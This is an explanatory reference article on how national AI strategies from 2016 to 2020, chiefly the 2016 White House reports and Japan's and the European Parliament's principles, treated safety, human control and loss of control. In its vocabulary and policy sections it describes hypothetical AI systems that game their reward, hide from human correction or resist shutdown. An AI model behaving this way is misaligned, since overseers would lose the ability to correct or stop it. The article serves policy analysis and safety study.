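# How national AI strategies of 2016 to 2020 treated safety and loss of control, and what followed

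## National AI strategies and what counts as safety in them

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals and measures for artificial intelligence across a country or the European Union. Canada published the first in March 2017, and dozens of governments followed before the end of 2020. Their strategies deal mostly with research money, skilled staff, data and industry. Many also discuss safety, which officials have taken to include things as different as making a self-driving car brake in fog, letting a doctor overrule a diagnostic program, and preventing a future system that nobody can switch off. After 2022, when chatbots built on large language models reached the general public, several governments turned to frontier-safety policy, meaning measures aimed at severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Whether the earlier strategies helped that turn, hindered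 it or had little to do with it depends partly on what kind of document a strategy is and what governments meant by safety.

### Who writes a strategy and what force it has

*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian research charity CIFAR, defined an AI strategy as a set of coordinated government policies that aim to maximise the benefits of AI for the economy and society and to minimise its costs. Because the definition required coordination, the survey's list of strategies excluded the United States, which paid for AI research and removed regulatory barriers without an overarching plan.

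Different kinds of organizations produced the national strategies. Three federal ministries were responsible for Germany's, and a government think tank, NITI Aayog, wrote India's. Japan set up an 11-member council that included the president of the University of Tokyo and the chairman of Toyota. *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (Dutton, 2018) reports that the British Embassy commissioned Mexico's strategy, a British government fund paid for it, and two consultancies developed it with the Mexican government. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* names the bodies responsible for 16 strategies. Ministries of economy, research and technology are the most common, and none of the bodies is a civil-protection or disaster agency.

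Strategies are not laws, and only nine of the 18 that Dutton examined for CIFAR came with money and specific policies. The other nine were "guiding documents" for later decisions. Kung (2020), in *Building an AI World*, the second edition of the same survey, found that most of the strategies published between November 2018 and January 2020 brought new money for only a few measures or none at all. Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021), in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights*, noted that clear goals and indicators of success were commonly missing. Their interviewees still found the documents useful, because civil-society groups could hold a government to its published commitments and companies looked in them for hints about coming regulation and funding. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that a record of published strategies shows policy intent, not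 progress. A sentence about safety in a strategy is therefore good evidence of what a government was willing to endorse, but it does little to show what the government did.

Bradley and colleagues also compared earlier lists of what a strategy usually contains and identified thirteen elements, among them research, talent, data, infrastructure and cybersecurity, ethics, regulation and foreign policy. Safety is not one of them, so readers have to look for it under ethics, cybersecurity and regulation, and sometimes in a paragraph about research funding.

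### How many appeared, and when

Two editions of the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, give different counts of the national AI strategies published by December 2020. The 2021 edition lists 32, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists 47.

| Year | AI Index, 2021 edition | Stanford HAI, 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 5 | 3 |
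| 2018 | 8 | 6 |
| 2019 | 13 | 24 |
| 2020 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 32 | 47 |

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) puts the number of national AI strategies at 49 by the end of 2020 and 95 by the end of 2025.

Some of the gap comes from drafts. The 2021 edition lists Cyprus, Poland and Uruguay as still consulting the public, and Argentina and Chile as having only announced a strategy, while the 2024 edition dates all five strategies to 2019 or 2020. Other differences probably arise because the later compilers recorded each country's most recent document. Japan moves from 2017 to 2019, and the United Kingdom from 2018 to 2021. These changes drop the earlier texts, which is a problem for anyone studying them. The 2024 edition also lists North Korea under 2020 and omits South Korea, which looks like a mistake.

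Both editions show no strategies in 2016 and a peak in 2019. The EU contributed to that peak through its Coordinated Plan of December 2018, which encouraged member states to have strategies in place by mid-2019.

If the EU counts as one jurisdiction, and documents with a narrower or wider subject stay out (Italy's white paper on public administration, Denmark's plan for digital growth), the first dozen were these:

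- 2017: Canada and Japan (March), Singapore (May), China (July), the United Arab Emirates (October), Finland (late in the year)
- 2018: Taiwan (January), France (March), the EU and the United Kingdom (April), Sweden and South Korea (May)

India and Mexico followed in June 2018 and Germany in November. The United States government had published three reports on AI in 2016 but did not issue a strategy until February 2019. Deciding which countries belong on such a list takes judgment. In the summer of 2018, Dutton wrote that Australia did not yet have a strategy. By December, in the CIFAR survey, he counted an Australian budget commitment as a funded strategy. Kung then moved Australia back among the countries still drafting one.

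### The vocabulary of safety

Suppose that a country's grid operator hands the balancing of electricity supply and demand to an AI system.

*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working correctly under errors, attacks or unfamiliar conditions. A robust system for managing a power grid would keep the lights on if a sensor failed or a heatwave went beyond anything in the training data. *Human oversight* means the arrangements that let a person monitor the system, step in, or overrule it, such as an engineer who watches the grid system and has the authority to cancel a planned power cut. *Controllability* is the property of a system that lets people supervise it, limit it and shut it down. The engineer's authority is of little use if the software can't hand back control. Some Chinese texts use the same word for national control over a technology, so a "controllable" chip may simply be one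 that no foreign supplier can withhold.

*Value alignment* means making an AI system's goals match what people intend. If a grid operator trains a system to minimise the cost of outages, and it learns to black out poor districts because outages cost less there, its goal does not match what the operator intended. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. This could happen gradually, if after ten years nobody on the staff can balance the grid by hand. It could also happen if the system blocks an order to stop because stopping would lower the score it was trained to raise.

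*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. A blackout across a continent that lasted for months might qualify. *General AI*, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The grid system, which can only balance a grid, is far from AGI. Loss of control does not require AGI, although most writers who worry about catastrophe have had very capable systems in mind.

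A strategy could devote a whole chapter to stress tests, security audits and backup sensors for this grid without addressing what happens if the operators want the system to stop and it carries on. Those measures all concern robustness, which can even conflict with the operators' ability to stop the system. Engineers make a system robust by getting it to reach its goal despite disturbances, and an order to shut down may be one more disturbance to overcome. Sweden's government, in Dutton's summary of its 2018 strategy, wanted AI applications that are ethical, safe, reliable and transparent. The grid system could meet all four criteria at launch and be indispensable a decade later.

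### What governments could have read by mid-2016

This vocabulary was already public when officials began drafting. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Its central argument is roughly that a machine far more capable than people could have almost any final goal, and that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it reach whatever goal it had. Such a machine would therefore tend to resist correction unless its makers had solved the problem of control beforehand.

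In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Thousands of people signed it, including leading AI researchers. The attached research agenda divided technical work on robustness into verification, validity, security and control, with control defined as whether people can still fix a system after they have built it wrong. "Robust" in that agenda therefore included loss of control, which the narrower meaning common in engineering leaves out.

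*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, appeared in June 2016 and was the easiest of these texts for a research ministry to use. Three of the six authors were at Google. The paper set aside extreme scenarios and described five practical problems, using an imaginary cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid breaking it (side effects), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). It might need more human feedback than anyone has time to give, try something dangerous while learning, or go wrong in a building unlike those it trained in. Only the last of these is robustness in the usual narrow sense.

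In an opinion survey in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds of this happening by some time between 2040 and 2050, and respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity at about one in three. Only 170 people answered, however, and 72 of those had attended conferences on AGI, so the sample was hardly neutral. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group of machine-learning researchers in the spring of 2016, but their results came out a year later. An official in mid-2016 could fairly have called the available estimates unreliable, but could less easily have claimed not to know about the subject.

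### Three ways to analyse the texts

Counting words is the easiest method. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) searched the parliamentary records of 81 countries for "artificial intelligence" and found 1,340 mentions in 2022. Its examples include a Zambian minister's statement about seasonal weather forecasts and a British member's questions about automated discrimination, which count equally toward the total. Word counts are even less reliable for safety, because the obvious search words have other meanings. "Control" turns up in "export control", "quality control" and "pest control", and French *contrôle* or German *Kontrolle* may mean only checking. A search for such words would also miss a warning about machines that "escape their makers".

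More refined counts bring their own distortions. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of Gulf countries' strategies, weights each term by its frequency in a document (TF) multiplied by its rarity across the collection (IDF):

TF-IDF = TF × IDF, where IDF = (number of documents) / (number of documents containing the term)

If "safety" occurs in all six of a set of strategies, its IDF is 6/6 = 1. If "superintelligence" occurs in only one, its IDF is 6/1 = 6, so a single mention weighs as much as six mentions of "safety", even if the sentence dismisses the idea as science fiction. (Many versions of the formula take the logarithm of the ratio, which gives "safety" a score of zero.) The study also gave a word in a title the same weight as one in a commitment. Topic modelling, in which an algorithm groups words that tend to occur together, has the opposite weakness, because one paragraph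 on loss of control in a long document will rarely be enough to form a topic. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes an early project that used this method to cluster 12 national strategies.

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies by assigning passages to categories of goals, approaches and principles, which they drew from the texts. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) started from a prepared scheme and added categories during reading, including "regulatory framework development". Coders can tell export control from human control, but if a category is defined broadly, a rule about shutting down runaway systems could easily be counted with a rule about drone licences. The published totals would then not show the difference.

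Close reading can distinguish between uses of the same phrase. *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026) collected every reference to education in Ghana's strategy over several readings and filed some under two headings. "AI-ready youth", for instance, counted as a purpose of the policy and, where the passage dealt with skills, as curriculum. Close reading also showed what was missing from the strategy. However, someone who searches eighty pages for loss of control will probably find a sentence that sounds like it, and may then make too much of that sentence. Close reading also requires knowing the language. Bradley and colleagues had to leave out the Polish, Cypriot, Latvian and Indonesian strategies because these had no authoritative English translation.

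### A five-level scale

This reference compares strategies on the one point at issue using its own scale, which no government or published study has adopted.

| Level | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | no mention of safety |
| 1 | safety of particular applications |
| 2 | human control stated as a principle |
| 3 | loss of control or catastrophic risk named |
| 4 | a concrete measure attached to that risk |

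Kung's survey is a partial precedent for the scale above. It scored every strategy's "specificity" from 0 to 5 in each of eight policy areas, with 1 for merely recognising that an area matters and 4 or 5 for specific measures, perhaps with money. Kung's scale measures how definite a plan is, while the scale above mainly measures which danger each strategy's authors had in mind and requires a definite plan only at the top.

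Some invented examples show how the levels work. "Driverless buses must pass a crash test and a security audit before they carry passengers" is level 1 because, although strict and precise, it concerns only one application. "The ministry will fund research on how to stop highly capable AI systems that resist shutdown" is level 4 because it names a form of loss of control and includes a measure to address it. A remark that such systems might one day resist shutdown, without any funding commitment, would be level 3. "AI must always remain under human control" would be level 2 because it states a principle but no danger.

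A document's level is that of its highest-level passage. A document that mentions loss of control only to dismiss it still reaches level 3, because the scale records whether officials wrote about the subject, not how seriously they took it. A higher level also doesn't mean safer policy, since the bus rule might well save more lives than a level 3 remark that nobody acts on. One sentence can raise a long document by two levels, so a score means little without the passage it is based on.

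## The United States in 2016: loss of control discussed and set aside

On 12 October 2016, five months before Canada published the first national AI strategy, the White House released two documents. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) surveyed the technology and made 23 recommendations. The *National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, from NITRD, the programme through which American agencies coordinate their research on computing and networks, set priorities for federal research. Neither was a national strategy by Dutton's definition, but in both, officials considered the possibility that people might fail to control advanced AI, and in the first they gave a reason why it should have little effect on what the government did.

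### The workshops and the request for information

The work began in May 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of public workshops and a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI. The subcommittee was part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Transportation and the CIA. One of its chairs was Ed Felten, a computer scientist who was then deputy chief technology officer. Felten thought at the outset that AI could do only narrow tasks and was nothing like the general, adaptable intelligence of people.

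Universities and other associations co-hosted five workshops. Dario Amodei spoke at the one on safety and control in June, the month *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Another speaker, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that because AI algorithms were so opaque, the best protection was to draw up a long list of bad outcomes and write a special test for each. Such a list can only contain failures that somebody has thought of. Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the control of very capable AI, raised a related worry in a written response. He wrote that machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, and that nobody should approach a superintelligent machine that way. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints part of his response.

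Critch was answering a request for information that the science office published in late June. The request listed eleven topics, the third of which was "the safety and control issues for AI", and capped answers at 2,000 words. According to the White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), 161 responses came from individuals, academics, non-profits and industry. They vary a good deal, and one member of the public wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Asimov's.

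### What the respondents asked for

Nick Bostrom answered for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His submission, which the science office printed with the others in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), put human-level AI possibly within decades. Without research on control, Bostrom wrote, people might find it hard to make such systems behave as their designers intended, and accidents could pose serious risks to society. Yet he called regulation on these grounds "extremely premature and undesirable". He wanted federal money for four research topics that he thought were ready to start:

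- scalable oversight, or keeping a system on course when human feedback is rare
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped
- reward hacking, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*
- value learning, or inferring what people want from their imperfect behaviour

The Future of Life Institute recommended that at least 5% of AI funding go to robustness, interpretability, value alignment and safety. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, so the recommendation would have meant roughly $55 million a year from them alone.

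The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest scientific society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. It still called safety research urgent and asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It considered losing control of an AI system "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The society worried about speed and scale, as in financial trading, where machines already made decisions faster than anyone could follow. It suggested that the government consider limiting both in some settings so that people could keep control, going further towards regulation on this point than Bostrom did.

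The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, dismissed fears of "rogue AI", saying they assume machines can become sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI explained the fear differently in his own response, writing that a system may pursue its programmed goal all too well when the goal is not quite what people intended. This concern does not depend on sentience, so the Chamber's objection does not address it. The Chamber also said existing law covered AI well, though it supported basic research into safety and bias.

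The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted officials to stop talking about doomsday and to intervene only when harm became realistic enough to merit it. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, asked the science office to help dispel the "alarmist myths", including the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. The Niskanen Center had a fair point about evidence, since nobody could quantify the risk. But its rule suits harms that a society can notice and then repair, and Bostrom doubted that loss of control would be such a harm.

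DeepMind's submission does not mention the possibility that people might fail to control AI, although Bostrom named two of the company's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who shared his long-term concerns. The submission covers privacy, fairness and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and describes AI as a tool that people will "design, control and direct".

So Bostrom, MIRI, the Chamber and the Niskanen Center all advised against broad regulation, and even the Chamber favoured some safety research. They disagreed about how much of it the government should pay for, what it should cover and whether officials should discuss the extreme cases in public. A few proposals do stand out from this pattern. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute wanted policies that would encourage AI developers to cooperate across companies and countries, so that a race did not tempt them to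 cut corners. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed compulsory transparency about the purpose and workings of all advanced AI, with research into finding hidden systems by the electricity, chips and bandwidth they use. (Hibbard was mainly afraid of AI that could manipulate hundreds of millions of people.)

### Extinct at worst

The council's main treatment of loss of control takes up about half a page. The council described the theory that a sufficiently intelligent AI could design a better one, which could design a better one again, until machines were far more intelligent than people. In a "dystopian vision" of this process, nobody could understand or control the machines, and humanity would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council added that science fiction had long used this scenario and that some influential industry leaders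 had recently drawn attention to it. It then presented a more positive view, which it attributed to many researchers, of AI systems as helpers and teammates.

The National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote in the covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. As evidence, the council cited decades of failed attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones and a history of over-optimistic predictions. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years.

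The council's "at least decades" was a reasonable guess in 2016, but the same document contained evidence that general AI could arrive sooner and that long-range forecasts were unreliable. The officials acknowledged that expert estimates for general AI began at 2030, and they cited Müller and Bostrom's survey for even odds of human-level AI by 2040. They also noted that image recognition had improved faster than experts expected, with the best error rate in one contest falling from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015. In a footnote, they mentioned a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

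A separate chapter on fairness, safety and governance deals with safety and control in existing systems. In it, the officials quoted all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, including the cleaning robot examples, and summed them up as the question of how to give machines common sense. That summary fits a robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical socket better than one that hides from people so that they can't report new messes, because the second robot has accurately learned what its reward depends on. The officials did not connect this behaviour with their earlier passage about machines beyond human control, although a system that evades human correction is a small case of loss of control.

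In the same chapter, the council set a strict rule that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they can be confident that it is safe and controllable. No agency received the job of enforcing this. In Recommendation 19, the council asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards a mature field of "AI safety engineering". AAAI had proposed nearly the same thing, but had also asked for funding.

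### The argument that policy should be the same either way

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether the fears were justified or not. Spelled out, the argument needs roughly four premises:

- General AI is decades away.
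- Dealing with today's security, privacy and safety problems is the best way to build the capacity to deal with extreme ones later.
- The government should in any case invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
- Nothing that would be useful only if the fears are justified has to start now.

The officials stated the first three but not the last, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. President Obama came close to stating it in an interview with *Wired*, when he supposed that later generations would see general AI coming and work out what to do.

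The premise about building capacity is plausible up to a point. A transport department that learns to test self-driving cars acquires engineers, methods and habits that it could use on something more dangerous. But some of the work on extreme risks had little to do with the products of 2016. No car or diagnostic program resisted being switched off, so an agency concerned only with present risks would have had no reason to fund research on interruptibility. The council covered this gap by adding long-term research to the package. It could recommend the same policy "either way" partly because the policy included this precaution against the feared outcome, which anyone certain that the fears were baseless would have had less reason to fund.

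If safety research needs a long lead time, the latest year it can start is the year general AI arrives minus the number of years the research takes. The two White House documents give figures for both. The National Science and Technology Council reported that major advances in computer science take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity, and NITRD noted that deep learning and the World Wide Web had each taken more than 30 years. For the arrival of general AI, the table uses the earliest expert estimate the council cited, the end of the 20-year period in its covering letter, and the 2040 date from the survey.

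| If general AI arrives in | Latest start with a 15-year lead | Latest start with a 30-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2015 | 2000 |
| 2036 | 2021 | 2006 |
| 2040 | 2025 | 2010 |

Four of the six dates had already passed when the council published. The comparison is rough, because the lead times describe commercial technologies, and a well-funded emergency effort might be much quicker. Research done too early may also be wasted, since nobody in 2016 knew what kind of system general AI would be. Still, officials used these same lead times to argue for more spending on AI research as a whole, but did not apply them to safety.

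A long lead time does not defeat the argument outright, because the package included long-term research. But it does undermine the step from "the same policies" to "little impact". Two governments can both fund safety research while one spends fifty times as much as the other, and a belief about the danger ought to influence how much they spend. The Future of Life Institute had proposed a minimum share, but the council did not name one.

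The argument is weaker if general AI might come sooner than expected, because waiting is safe only if the warning leaves enough time for research and legislation. By the council's own figures, forecasts were of little use beyond ten years, while new techniques took fifteen years or more to mature. A government that waited for a reliable forecast would therefore start at least five years late. It would also lack policies that make sense mainly if the fears are justified, such as a duty on laboratories to report dangerous capabilities or legal power to halt a training run. Preparing such measures in advance takes few resources, but it is a separate policy choice.

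The argument was close to right as advice about regulation in 2016, and the people most worried about loss of control mostly gave the same advice. But the argument was weak on how much research to fund and did not cover what to do if the timetable proved wrong. "Near-to-medium term" could mean three years or fifteen, and the officials did not specify when to revisit the question.

### Approval from both sides

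The two groups that might have objected were fairly content. MIRI called the result "very promising" and the policy recommendations about general AI "reasonable". It was pleased that the White House had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh who thought the fears overblown, was pleased for the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that the council "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", meaning the point at which machines overtake people. The officials had not quite ignored the idea, since they considered it and gave reasons for setting it aside. Bundy repeated their same-policies argument with approval and saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future.

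Bundy criticized the council on other subjects. He thought it had not explained how to make machine-learning programs account for their outputs, had not discussed the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collect, and had not helped the public understand that a program can be world-class at Go and useless at driving. On employment, he complained that the council had missed the mismatch between how fast AI develops and how slowly societies adjust. This is much the same as the objection about lead times, though he applied it to jobs and not to safety.

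The passage gave people who worried about loss of control official recognition and a line about research, but it also stated that the worry "should not be the main driver" of policy, which suited people who didn't share it. MIRI and Bundy could therefore both approve, and neither had a reason to press the council on amounts or dates.

### Milestones towards general AI

A policy of waiting required someone to monitor progress toward general AI. At the workshops, officials asked researchers how a government could tell that it was approaching, and reported three kinds of answer. Some researchers would look for a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others would look for a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed several. The rest named particular technical problems, most often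 transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to another. The council's example was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. Large language models have since done all of this, so at least that milestone has been passed.

The council then asked the subcommittee on machine learning and AI to monitor developments, report regularly to senior members of the administration, especially on milestones, and update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed (Recommendation 10). The subcommittee was also to consider reporting to the public "when appropriate". The council asked the government to watch progress in other countries (Recommendation 11) and asked companies to keep the government informed, including about milestones they were likely to reach soon (Recommendation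 12).

These ideas were sensible, but companies had no obligation to tell the government anything, and the council itself foresaw that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive. The council also didn't specify what officials should do when they learned that a milestone had been reached, and a warning is less useful without such a plan.

It is uncertain whether anyone carried out the recommendations. The subcommittee's charter ran only from May 2016 to 31 July 2017, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a group for users of high-performance computers, and a new president took office three months after the council published. The subcommittee did survive in some form, since NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018), a collection of public comments from the autumn of that year, still mentions it alongside a newer Select Committee on AI. That doesn't show whether it tracked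 milestones, and neither does the lack of a well-known public report, because its reports were to go to senior officials and publication was optional. Recommendation 12 is similarly hard to check because a company could have met it informally, for example by phone.

### Strategy 4 of the research plan

The research plan got less press attention, as the Computing Community Consortium (2016), an American association of computer scientists, remarked a week after the plan's release. A task force drafted it on the subcommittee's instructions and organised it into seven strategies. The fourth was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, with the aim of making them "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". This was an early official use of "trustworthy", a term the EU later adopted as its own.

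Strategy 4 starts from four sources of hazard. In complex environments, a system can encounter conditions its designers never considered. Systems that keep learning after their release may develop behaviour that is hard to predict, which the plan calls emergent behaviour. Goal misspecification occurs because it is difficult to translate what people want into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from what the programmer intended. The last source is human-machine interaction, since people respond to a system in different ways and some of those responses may be unsafe.

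Robustness, in the narrow sense, deals with the first of these hazards and some of the second. Value alignment is meant to solve goal misspecification, and a system can have this problem even when it works perfectly. The task force listed goal misspecification alongside ordinary engineering difficulties, treating it as a normal subject for federal research and avoiding any argument about superintelligence.

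Most of Strategy 4 concerns explanations, user trust, verification and defence against attacks. In the part on trust, the task force wrote that people tend to trust complex systems that are, among other things, "recoverable", so that a user can take back control. The strategy then closes with a paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". In two sentences, fewer than a hundred words, it raises the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers, and calls for research with four aims:

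- *Self-monitoring* architectures would check whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals. If a program for managing a warehouse rewrote its own planning code, a separate component might compare its new decisions with the old instructions.
- *Confinement* would keep a system from getting out while people are still evaluating it, for example by running it on computers with no outside connection.
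- *Value learning* would let a system infer what its users want, so that nobody has to write down every rule.
- *Value frameworks resistant to self-modification* would come with a proof that the system's values stay the same however much it rewrites the rest of itself.

Of the four aims, only value learning also appears among the topics Bostrom had submitted. Interruptibility is a notable omission because none of the aims directly concerns whether people can stop a system that has already left confinement. The aims may also conflict, which the task force did not discuss. A proof that a system's values will not change is welcome if those values are right, but the plan itself identified goal misspecification as a hazard, and a system that preserves a mistaken goal through every revision could be harder to correct.

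NITRD clearly knew the literature on the subject, though. A footnote to the strategy cites *Concrete Problems*, the research priorities attached to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk". NITRD was cautious about dates for general AI, but under Strategy 1 it listed general-purpose AI as a goal for long-term federal research. The government was therefore proposing to help build the kind of system whose safety Strategy 4 was meant to secure.

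It is unclear how much money went to the four aims. The plan sets priorities but no budget for them, and it leaves the detailed roadmaps to others. The National Science and Technology Council expected federal spending on unclassified AI research to reach $1.2 billion in 2016, up from $1.1 billion, but it gave no separate figure for safety. Agencies may have paid for work on value learning or confinement under other headings, such as robotics or cybersecurity. The government kept using the plan and revised it under the next president, in NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019).

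### Ratings on the five-level scale

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is at level 3 because it named both loss of control and extinction. It falls short of level 4 because the council presented the monitoring in Recommendation 10 as a way to forecast progress in general, and did not tie it to the danger that machines might escape control. One could still argue for level 4, since the recommendation gave a named body a definite task.

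The research plan narrowly reaches level 4. The task force described a system that could change itself away from its designers' goals, and listed four lines of research specific enough for an agency to write a call for proposals. A stricter reader could require a budget and rate the plan at level 3. Without the two-sentence closing paragraph of Strategy 4, the plan would be at level 2, for the idea that users should be able to take back control.

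## Control as a stated principle in Japan, the European Parliament and China, 2016 to 2017

In April 2016, a month before the White House announced its workshops on AI, Japan's communications ministry proposed to the other G7 governments that people should be able to control AI systems. The European Parliament adopted a similar principle in February 2017, and in July China's State Council, the national cabinet, published a plan that called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". American officials had described how people might lose control of AI but argued that this should change little. Officials in Tokyo and Beijing endorsed control but said little about how people might lose it. The European Parliament did much the same, but only after its members had cut an explicit warning from the first draft.

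### Japan takes human control to the G7

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications, took up AI because its officials expected AI systems to connect to one another over the internet. In *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, the law professor Souichirou Kozuka traces the work to an early 2015 study group of twelve members, including engineers, economists and industry representatives but no lawyers. A conference with 47 members and a sub-group on legal risks replaced it in February 2016.

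In April 2016 the G7's ministers for information technology met in Takamatsu, Japan. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, presented eight principles for AI developers, set out in her ministry's one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The third, the principle of controllability, reads in full, "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". "Robustness and dependability" come under a separate principle of security, and danger to people's lives and bodies comes under a principle of safety. The ministry therefore separated control from robustness, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research agenda had treated control as a branch of robustness.

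The Nation Thailand's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a report from Tokyo before the meeting, described the proposal in more dramatic terms. It mentioned predictions that AI would outdo human brains by 2045 and growing calls to stop AI programmes "from running out of control and harming humans". It also said that Japan wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". The page that Takaichi presented contains no such predictions or fears. It proposes that governments start discussing a guideline, modelled on the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security.

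### The draft guidelines of July 2017

A third group of experts, the Conference toward AI Network Society, developed the eight principles into draft guidelines between October 2016 and July 2017. According to slides by Tsuchiya (2018), its members came from industry and universities, and government agencies, research institutes and an industry group sent observers. The conference added a ninth principle, on collaboration between developers, and wrote comments on how to apply each principle.

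The 2017 principle of controllability speaks to developers. As Kozuka describes it and the comments on it, they should consider:

- testing a system before anyone uses it in real life ("verification and validation in advance")
- having people supervise it while it runs
- preparing countermeasures, such as shutting it down or cutting it off from the network

For an AI system that balances a power grid, this might mean months of trials on a simulated grid, an engineer on duty, and a switch that disconnects the software. Using the switch would be difficult because someone would then have to balance the grid by hand.

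The Japanese conference's advice included shutdown, which the American research plan of 2016 did not list among its long-term aims. But the conference treated shutdown as a feature that a developer adds. It did not address interruptibility, the research topic that Bostrom had raised with the White House, so a developer could follow all of the conference's advice and still build a system with an incentive to resist being stopped.

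Testing beforehand also has a limit if a system keeps learning afterwards. The conference partly addressed this through its principle of transparency, which Kozuka reads as asking developers to make it possible to reconstruct how a self-learning system came to cause harm, even when the change happened after they had finished their code. In July 2018, the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) proposed a second set of principles for people who use AI, because a system's outputs or programs might keep changing in use.

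The objections of developers and industry are harder to establish. Kozuka names no company that opposed the guidelines, though he describes several features that would have met a developer's likely complaints. The conference called its text non-binding "soft law", promised to favour no particular technology, and wanted to avoid placing an "excessive burden" on developers. The guidelines also left out legal liability, so they don't settle whether a developer who skipped the recommended tests would be negligent, and they contain nothing on enforcement. Kozuka attributes this approach to a Japanese habit of avoiding early legislation for fear of stifling a new technology. He suspects that the guidelines even offered developers a "safe harbour", since a company that had followed them could show that it had acted in good faith.

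If the newspaper was right about compulsory rules in April 2016, industry had got most of what it could want by July 2017. But the ministry had mentioned only a guideline on its own page, so the retreat may have been smaller than it looks.

The draft had more reach abroad than in Japan. In October 2017 the OECD and the ministry held a symposium where two members of the conference presented it, and the OECD adopted its own AI principles in 2019. In Japan, the ministry had no authority over the national AI strategy of March 2017, which came from a different council. In April 2018 the Cabinet Office set up another group to write principles for a "human-centred" AI society, with the ministry's draft as one of its discussion papers. Kozuka presents this as an ordinary case of Japanese ministries doing overlapping work until the cabinet coordinates them.

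### One recital in the European Parliament

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the European Parliament's first major text on the subject, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), for its Committee on Legal Affairs. Most of it concerns who pays when a robot causes damage. The draft of 31 May 2016 opens with lettered recitals, which give reasons for the resolution but require nothing. In recital I, Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades. If people did not prepare for this, it could challenge humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" and perhaps also its capacity to be in charge of its destiny and "to ensure the survival of the species".

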